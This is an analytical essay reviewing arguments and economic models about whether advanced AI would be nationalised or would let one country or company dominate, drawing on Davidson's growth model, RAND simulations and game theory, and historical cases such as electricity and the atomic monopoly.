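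The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, along with five other claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. The second objection is fair, because a slow start could still lead to very different effects later. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their case rests on the steps needed to turn a capability into effects, and that these steps would remain even if progress became much faster.

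However, some uses need very few of those steps. A hospital system may take years to reorganise around AI, but an intelligence agency that wants to break into foreign networks needs only a small team, access to the model and permission to act. A developer can also put copies of the model to work on its own research without persuading any customer to change. The distinction between capability and power therefore casts more doubt on quick economic dominance than on the claim that security services will want the system early.

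Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction that bears on the first premise. They do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI forecasts had become about as accurate as experts' forecasts. The prediction about forecasting now depends on AI not becoming much more accurate than that, and a government would gain a great deal from a system that did become much more accurate.

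Narayanan and Kapoor, two leading critics of the inevitability argument, prefer resilience, which means many separate defences across society, to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. In their update, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. But they warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. They think this failure is a real possibility because the federal government is slow and intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large.

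### What officials notice

Aschenbrenner expects officials in Washington and Beijing to take notice as AI starts to automate software engineering, revenues rise sharply and companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters. The third premise looks safe if it means only that states will take notice. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, before any of these signs had appeared.

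Officials may still focus on the wrong things. Ding and Dafoe examine American fears of Japanese technology in the 1980s. In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries, although many of the tools were standard products made in several countries. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that had been reducing US dependence on Japan.

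Military planners overlooked the importance of rayon fibre. When the clothing company Avtex announced in November 1988 that it was closing, the armed forces found that nobody else made the fibre they needed for missiles and rockets. Officials had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open. Ding and Dafoe advise leaders on how to choose strategic assets, but this case is a reason not to assume that leaders will choose that way.

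Officials hear even less agreement about AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that misjudges a system could therefore seize one that gives it no great advantage, or fail to seize one that would.

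Uneven progress could also mean that governments face the decision sooner. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. A government might have to decide what to do about such a system while it was still far from being able to do most office work.

### Security arguments as a shield for companies

Another objection is that companies talk about national security because it benefits them. In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says talk of an arms race with China brings the industry government support, wins it favours in exchange for unproven technology and helps companies avoid scrutiny of the safety of military AI.

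Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, summarize the usual argument: that the United States must lead in AI to compete with China, that it depends on its biggest companies for that lead, and that regulation or antitrust action would therefore hand victory to China. Its proponents welcome only one form of government involvement, public funding for research. Sitaraman and Pascal quote an article in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says "there is no third option" besides AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian alternative.

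Companies and their staff have an interest in this debate. Pruet and colleagues wrote their paper at OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang was running a company with US military contracts when his paper with Hendrycks and colleagues appeared. But an interested party can still be right, and security arguments can also cost companies a lot of money. Controls on chip sales, strict protection of model weights and vetting of staff all restrict what developers can do, and developers would lose their independence if governments acted on Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

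Sitaraman and Pascal reply better by accepting that AI matters for security but denying that this is a reason to leave companies alone. They argue that security calls for regulation like that of public utilities, and for the government to have its own computing centres, models and expert staff. A state with its own experts would depend less on contractors and could judge more accurately what companies try to sell it. Their reply rejects the inference from "AI matters for security" to "do not regulate", but the inevitability argument does not include that inference, so it does not challenge the first three premises.

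### From monitoring to ownership

"Private hands" can mean that a company owns a system or that it decides freely what to do with it. A state can leave ownership alone and still take away much of the freedom:

| Form of involvement | What the state could do | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Demand reports on large training runs, or station officials inside the company | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
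| Buying | Pay for particular systems or joint research | Defence contracts |
| Conditions | Require staff clearances, protection against theft or approval before release | Approval of new drugs |
| Control of customers | Decide who may use the system, and for what | Licences for arms exports |
| Shared management | Appoint directors or hold a share that carries a veto | "Golden shares" in privatised companies |
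| Ownership | Buy most or all of the company | The US government's majority stake in General Motors in 2009 |

Another option would be the public computing centres and models that Sitaraman and Pascal propose. The state would build its own capacity alongside private companies without taking over any of them.

Some analysts expect "soft nationalisation", in which the US government gradually adds controls as its security concerns grow and takes full ownership only as a last resort. But banks and drug companies also face inspections, licences and limits on what they may sell, and few people would call them nationalised. If every such control counts as soft nationalisation, the prediction is almost certain to come true and gives little information about AGI in particular.

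The reasons to expect the government to stop short of ownership are mainly practical. Large technology companies have built AI into the rest of their business, so a government could not easily remove the AI part and run it separately. Ownership would also be very expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP, which would be roughly $120 billion today. Pruet and colleagues estimate that private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and that the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The US Defense Department's whole budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. A government can get the results of this private spending by becoming a customer and setting conditions.

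Aschenbrenner's forecast allows for government contracts as well as nationalisation, so he could be right even if the companies keep most of their independence. Anyone making the stronger forecast that the state will absorb the developers has to explain why lesser controls would fail.

The government could impose and pay for better security against foreign spies without owning the system. The risk that a chief executive uses the system to stage a coup is a stronger reason for public control, but public ownership would only shift that danger to political leaders. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a political leader commanding a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular uprising.

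## Economic models of a lead in AGI

A country might come to dominate others by growing so much faster that they no longer mattered economically, without fighting them or taking over a company. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AGI could do this. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out military threats to focus on economic output.

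### Growth that speeds up

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The US economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and would remain so if both grew at the same rate.

Davidson expects AGI to change this, provided that machines take over physical work as well as office work. A rich country today can't quickly turn its extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could build more chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more chips and robots. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with an equation:

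Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k is the strength of the feedback. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 25 and 10:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
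| 20 | 50 | 12.5 | 4 |
| 36 | 250 | 15.6 | 16 |

The larger country's output would become infinite in year 40. This is impossible in a real economy, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration before some physical limit slows growth.

The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, 60 years behind, and would reach an output of 25 in year 60. The lag stays at 60 years while the gap in output grows, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars.

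Growth has to become very fast before an initial economic lead makes one country dominant. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% annual growth, the rival would take about 14 years to reach the leader's current size. If the leader stays 14 years ahead and output eventually doubles every two years, its lead will be equal to seven doublings, making its economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

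Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the models and calls their forecasts of output "radically assumption-sensitive".

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. But countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining 75% and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

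The United States could hardly gain that share through bargaining. Threatening to stop trading would give it little leverage, because without trade its share of world output would shrink towards 0%. Davidson adds that a century of trade has not given it a majority of world output.

One argument is that AI could raise the US share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces one dollar of output for every three produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, it would produce eight dollars for every three elsewhere, or about 72% of the total. The same relative growth would give China two thirds.

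This comparison overstates the leader's prospects, because other countries never had to decide whether to unite against a British economy bigger than all of theirs together. Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with less than a tenth of world output.

A bloc could pass the threshold sooner. Davidson's rounded figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. They add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any one member left.

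No country can make everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on companies in many countries, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept the loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have the same share. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it to negotiate a better deal. And if its output were doubling every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss.

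This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of its output while the others lose only one third of theirs, the leader's share drops to about 43% and it can no longer outgrow them. A leader that depends on one foreign supplier for an essential machine could easily lose more than the others.

### Copying

Forethought's essay gives much more weight to copying. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made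 similar models much easier to build.

A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its technology from spreading to other countries, which Davidson suspects might be extremely hard. Foreign developers can distil any system the leader sells access to, and foreign engineers can reverse-engineer a robot or a phone. The government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies, because each sale also helps the buyer's country learn how to make the product. This is the kind of externality that Ding and Dafoe look for in a strategic asset.

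Companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad. AGI would give the United States a vast supply of cognitive labour. That labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If the US government banned such sales, American companies would lose much revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors.

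Davidson is least certain about this part of the argument. Copiers start with clues that the inventor lacked, and AI can speed up their work too. But if their AI is much weaker than the leader's, they may need months to understand a machine that the leader has already replaced. How well copying works therefore depends partly on how far behind the copiers' AI is, or on whether the leader's companies sell them access to better AI.

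### Who would make the effort

The last objection is that excluding others from trade sets a precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The argument about governments is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to a bloc of countries. In the 50.5% bloc above, the United States contributes 25 of the 50.5 percentage points. It and any one other member could together outgrow the rest of the bloc, so its allies would have good reason to consider that risk before joining.

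Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block the spread of its technology. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. The United States has many competing companies, and many Americans would object to cutting off other democracies and making everyone poorer, including themselves. He suggests it might still happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to control the economy, or if a bloc led by the United States extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China and its partners could do the same if China led.

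Even then the advantage might not last. A country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests it could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have an enormous and lasting advantage. But a country with 60% of output might only be able to claim 60% of those resources, especially if others anticipated the attempt. Its existing lead would then become permanent but no bigger.

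### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need to monopolise frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. While the monopoly lasted, it would need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings).

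The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company could not buy half of it. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If its robots and factories doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. But Davidson expects physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. If its lead were six months, it would have to double its capital every three weeks to reach the same $512 trillion.

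He later added that the relevant doubling time is the one after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when faster doubling is more plausible. He still calls the outcome plausible but unlikely. A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals, because it makes its own decisions about what to sell. But its government would have strong security reasons to intervene before the company owned more industrial capacity than the rest of the world.

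### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma's model for RAND includes catching up in its equations, whereas Davidson treats copying as an obstacle outside the equation. Sytsma's model tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc: how good their AI technology is (T), how widely they deploy it (D), and how much hardware they have to run it on (H). Together these determine the gap in income per person (Y).

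Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

Change in T = φ + λ₁T + βD

Change in D = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ(D − H)

Change in H = ψ + μY + λ₃H

| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
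| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | Learning from use, as wider deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Wider deployment because the technology is better | 0 to 1 |
| λ₂ | Closing of the deployment gap as the leader's market fills up and the follower imitates | −0.36 to −0.09 |
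| τ | Slower deployment because of a hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Investment of extra income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λ₃ | Closing of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |

The τ term applies only when D is greater than H, that is, when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows. In that case H also replaces D in the first equation, because the leader learns only from the AI it can run. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the income gap is T + D. If investment responds slowly, income takes longer to reach that level.

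A positive λ₁ is the model's version of an intelligence explosion, and it always makes the gaps widen within the ranges above. But they can also widen when λ₁ is negative. Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, this happens if:

βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the two forces that close the gaps.

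Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the blocs converge. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, so the blocs diverge.

Suppose T and D both equal 1. In the first case, each gap loses 0.2 and gains 0.1 over a year, so it shrinks by 10%. In the second, each gap loses 0.2 and gains 0.3, so it grows by 10%. At that growth rate, a leader that began with twice the follower's technology and twice its deployment would start with four times the follower's income and have 100 times as much after about 12 years.

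When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over. The leader invests its extra income in hardware, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns still more. The gaps then widen if:

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

Whether the gaps widen depends heavily on how much the leader invests. If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the gaps widen when β is above 0.2. If μ is instead 0.01, β would have to be above 3.8, far outside the range Sytsma considers. A μ of 0.1 corresponds to spending about 10% of national output on AI infrastructure, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation. The bottom of Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to 0.3%, which is closer to the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. In this example, the hardware loop needs far more investment than that to overcome the follower's catching up.

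### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, choosing the uncertain values at random from the ranges above. In about a fifth of them the blocs converged. In 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income:

| Head start | Investment | Converge | Diverge, but stay below 100-fold | Reach 100-fold |
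|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

In the model, a head start is a period during which the leader gets extra growth, so a three-month head start doesn't mean the follower is three months behind. A longer head start barely changed how often the blocs diverged, but it made the gap much larger by year 20. Divergence could also be mild, as in the middle group, where the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

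To become 100 times richer than the follower in 20 years, the leader's economy must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached this 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had self-reinforcing technology. The hardware loop accounted for 80, and the loop between use and technology for 2. Sytsma counted every case with a positive λ₁ as self-reinforcing technology, even if the other loops contributed. Most leaders without plentiful hardware soon reach hardware limits, which helps explain why the loop between use and technology rarely produced the gap alone. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

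These shares depend on the range chosen for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. The simulations draw λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five eighths of that range is positive. A positive λ₁ makes technology self-reinforcing, so about five of every eight simulations are certain to diverge.

Of the 4,000 simulations, about 2,500 should have had a positive λ₁, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing, and about 1,500 a negative one. A 100-fold gap appeared in 1,942 of the first group, or roughly 78%, but in only 82 of the second, or roughly 5%. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a one-in-five chance, and accepted the rest of the model, would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% across all the simulations.

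The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves as quickly as if computing power doubled every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automating AI research might make this four times as fast, adding 4.2 to the rate. Sytsma assumes that half of this added progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the advantage remains after others have copied what they can. The result is 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be 0.21, and technology would be self-reinforcing in about 40% of simulations.

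This calculation also doesn't match the equation. A leader that gains a fixed amount of extra progress each year widens the gap at a steady pace, but in the equation λ₁ multiplies the gap, so the gap grows faster as it widens. The calculation therefore better supports a steadily growing lead than an accelerating one.

### Whether the follower can respond

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies, which slows the leader's research and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

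| Strongest version of the policy | 100-fold gaps averted with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gaps averted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works poorly against an intelligence explosion because it doesn't remove the cause. The strongest version lowers λ₁ by 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24, and the gap still reinforces itself. Without an explosion, the leader depends on learning from use and investing its income, and denial weakens both. Strong denial averted about a quarter of the explosion cases when the follower applied it earlier, at a smaller income gap.

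The figure of 92.8% comes from only about 80 simulations. It also depends on the assumption that a country with a fifth of its rival's income per person can cut off the rival's supplies. To do that, the follower would have to control something the leader needed and could not quickly replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines, and most followers control nothing comparable.

Sytsma's model leaves out most of what Davidson considers important about copying. It has no trade in goods and services between the blocs, so American companies cannot help German factories build robots. It also combines the leader's self-improvement and the follower's copying in a single number, λ₁. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates the two. Its follower starts six months behind and advances through both its own research and diffusion from the leader.

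Sytsma's model also assumes that the follower's rate of catching up doesn't depend on its circumstances. In reality, a follower with more to copy might catch up faster. Sytsma notes that if this rate rose as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge, and the gap would level off at some very large size instead of growing without end. The main model also assumes that AI can replace any human worker and that developers can deploy it reliably. If people remained necessary for some work, extra AI would often add less to income, and the feedback through deployment would be weaker.

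The model also traces only income, so even a 100-fold gap would not show that the leader could coerce the follower.

### The decision to accelerate

Governments can decide whether to race without knowing which of these models is right. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND report, models that decision as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

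Acceleration is the better choice for each country, whatever the other does, if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 60 = 12 in expected benefits, before subtracting c. If c is 5, both countries accelerate and expect 65 each, although they would have had 70 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c either way and does better by trying to win. The countries then need a way to assure each other that they are holding back, which Abraham and colleagues stress requires verification.

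The earlier models are relevant to the difference between A and B. If the leader's technology soon spreads, as Davidson expects by default, B is close to A and there is little reason to take risks to be first. If a lead grows into a 100-fold income gap, the difference is huge. But two countries convinced that the first to build AGI will dominate could both speed up development and take on the risks of doing so, even if the technology would have reached the loser within months.

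Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. But Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both see the same risks and rewards, which leaves out much of what makes real agreements difficult. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also lets the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that both would do so even though cooperation would bring the highest growth.

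## What earlier general-purpose technologies and weapons monopolies show

Economic models of a lead in AGI depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how quickly a follower could copy the leader, so both sides also argue from history. People who expect gradual diffusion usually cite electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change economies and armies. People who expect a decisive advantage cite wars in which one side had much newer weapons, and the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs.

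### Electricity in armies and navies

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) examine how electricity affected military power from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They chose electricity because economists treat it as the standard example of a general-purpose technology, people often compare AI to it, and historians had paid little attention to its military effects. They draw mainly on engineers' trade journals, military records and the writings of officers who introduced electrical equipment.

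The 2021 preprint *Engines of Power* found that electricity improved many kinds of military work, mostly in ways nobody had predicted. It powered searchlights, let a ship fire all its guns together and carried messages. Experts and journalists had expected an electric superweapon, and in 1911 a magazine imagined that by 1950 guns and explosives would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow. According to the preprint, even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", though Russian forces were already jamming the radios of Japanese warships that year.

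Electricity also strengthened armies indirectly, through factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the time it ended. Wartime spending drove much of that increase, but mass production on that scale needed abundant, cheap power.

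All of this took a long time. The preprint gives dates for radio:

| Stage | Navies | Air forces |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich Hertz demonstrates radio waves | 1888 | 1888 |
| First military equipment | British fleet, 1900 | Aircraft, 1916–18 |
| First use in war | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | First World War, with very poor results |
| Widespread adoption | Britain, 1914 | Germany, 1938 |

Even the British navy, an early adopter, needed 26 years to get from the discovery to a "patchy global network". The 50-year figure for air forces overstates the delay, since nobody had an aeroplane until 1903. Some delays had little to do with equipment. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

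### Who gained from electricity

Ding and Dafoe argue that military gaps can persist or widen as general-purpose technologies spread. Some political scientists expect the gaps to narrow, because private companies develop these technologies and sell them widely. But an army that buys a dynamo still has to get electricians, spare parts and suppliers from the civilian economy. Before the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

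Their main test compares Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic companies, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies. When the First World War cut off imports, Russian industry could not make the high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments it had been buying abroad. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans intercepted its marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

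Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, to test whether Russia failed simply because it was poor or its armed forces were badly run. Submarines changed naval warfare in the same period but had few civilian uses, and Russia came much closer to Britain with them. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and one class of Russian submarines sank eight. Russia also launched the first minelaying submarine. A submarine fleet needed a small group of specialists, which Russia had, whereas electrification needed skilled people almost everywhere.

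The submarine comparison makes their explanation more convincing, though they acknowledge that a single case is limited evidence. Britain was also so far ahead of Russia industrially that the result may be a poor guide to two rivals as close as the United States and China.

The study also makes electricity a less clear argument against lasting advantages. Russia could buy the same equipment as Britain and still remain behind for decades. This counts against the idea that whoever invents a technology first will dominate, but it suggests that a country with the right industries and workers might keep a military advantage long after its rivals get the technology.

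Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not appear until around the 2050s. That date assumes that training people and reorganising armed forces will take about as long as they did a century ago.

### Ding's theory of rising powers

Ding makes a similar argument about economic power in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, whereas the usual theory is that it rises by dominating the newest industries. Spreading the technology requires what he calls "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give large numbers of ordinary engineers the necessary knowledge. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review the book in *Jeffrey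 Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replies to them.

In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain led because mechanisation spread across many industries. Its mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the Second Industrial Revolution, the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout its factories, even though Germany had the most celebrated chemists and the strongest chemical industry.

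Japan is the most useful case because the usual theory predicted a change of leadership that did not happen. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely in the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan in 2000–05.

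David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan was still a serious challenger. In the early 1990s its total output reached 71% of the American level and its output per person about 85%, while China's total output is now around 65%. This answers the point about size well, but Kang also blames Japan's long stagnation on its failure to reform its economy. Ding's reply does not rule that out, so slow adoption of computers may have been only one of several problems.

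Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding infers which institutions were good at spreading technology from the fact that it spread. Ding concedes that his book does not specify the right institutions in advance, and that they changed from evening lectures in one revolution to computer science degrees in another, but he says their function stayed the same. Identifying the institutions afterward is reasonable in a history, but it makes the theory harder to test on a country whose success is still uncertain.

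Daniel Drezner adds two practical problems. General-purpose technologies are hard to identify early on, as Ding acknowledges. Their effects also take so long that a change of leadership begins decades before anyone can see it. A government that followed Ding's advice would have to spend money on training now for benefits that its successors would receive.

Ding applies the theory to AI and concludes that the United States is better placed than China because its computer scientists and AI specialists are likely to be spread more widely through the economy. Under his theory, then, one country can still win, but it need not be the country where a company built the first system.

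### Armies from different decades

The examples used to argue for a decisive advantage concern military power rather than productivity. Kokotajlo relies on such examples to claim that a 30-year lead was once enough for world domination. One is a thought experiment in which all of 1939 Germany travels back to 1910 and fights the rest of the world.

He expresses the odds in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which is roughly the advantage he thinks it had over Poland.

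A reader replied that Germany's war effort would quickly have collapsed. The Germany of 1939 depended on foreign trade, including supplies from the Soviet Union, and lacked the fuel and munitions reserves for a long campaign. Tsarist Russia could not have provided the same goods, and the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used its industry, or reorganised its own economy within a year or two. When the reader insisted that the fuel would not have lasted, Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right.

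Part of the objection applies only to time travel, since a real leader would not lose its suppliers merely by being ahead. But it might lose them if it tried to dominate everyone, because many of them would be in the countries it was threatening. The United States has this weakness because it depends on chip-making machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

The Gulf War of 1991 avoids this difficulty because it was fought between two real armies. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after a ground campaign of about 100 hours. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the war to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do, and argues that a far shorter lead in superintelligence would also be decisive.

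The Gulf War shows that a technological lead can overwhelm a large army. But the coalition also had better-trained troops and far richer economies behind it, so technology explains only part of the result. Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The coalition also limited its aim to freeing Kuwait, and it left Saddam Hussein in power.

Kokotajlo's critic cited Afghanistan, also one of Mateusz's examples, as a case where the stronger side lost politically despite a similar gap. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the war with the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. Expelling an army from a small country was evidently much easier than controlling a population for years, and world domination would require lasting control.

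### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage but did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react to it. The monopoly did not prevent a Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of Berlin that summer.

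In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin explained why American leaders did not know how long their atomic monopoly would last. Forecasts ranged from two years to forever. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, settled on 20 years, partly because he had secretly bought 97% of the world's known uranium. He could not mention this to people without security clearance, so he could not properly defend his estimate. Many physicists knew how good their Soviet colleagues were and expected the monopoly to last about five years. By 1949 most people had settled on a compromise that nobody could justify, which was five to ten more years.

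The Soviet Union caught up in building an atomic bomb through several routes by which AI capabilities might also spread. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, which the American scientists had not known when they started. The US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, before the war ended, and Soviet officials translated it and distributed it widely. Spies supplied about 1,000 pages of technical material. The most important thing they reported was that a plutonium bomb has to work by implosion, with explosives squeezing the metal from all sides.

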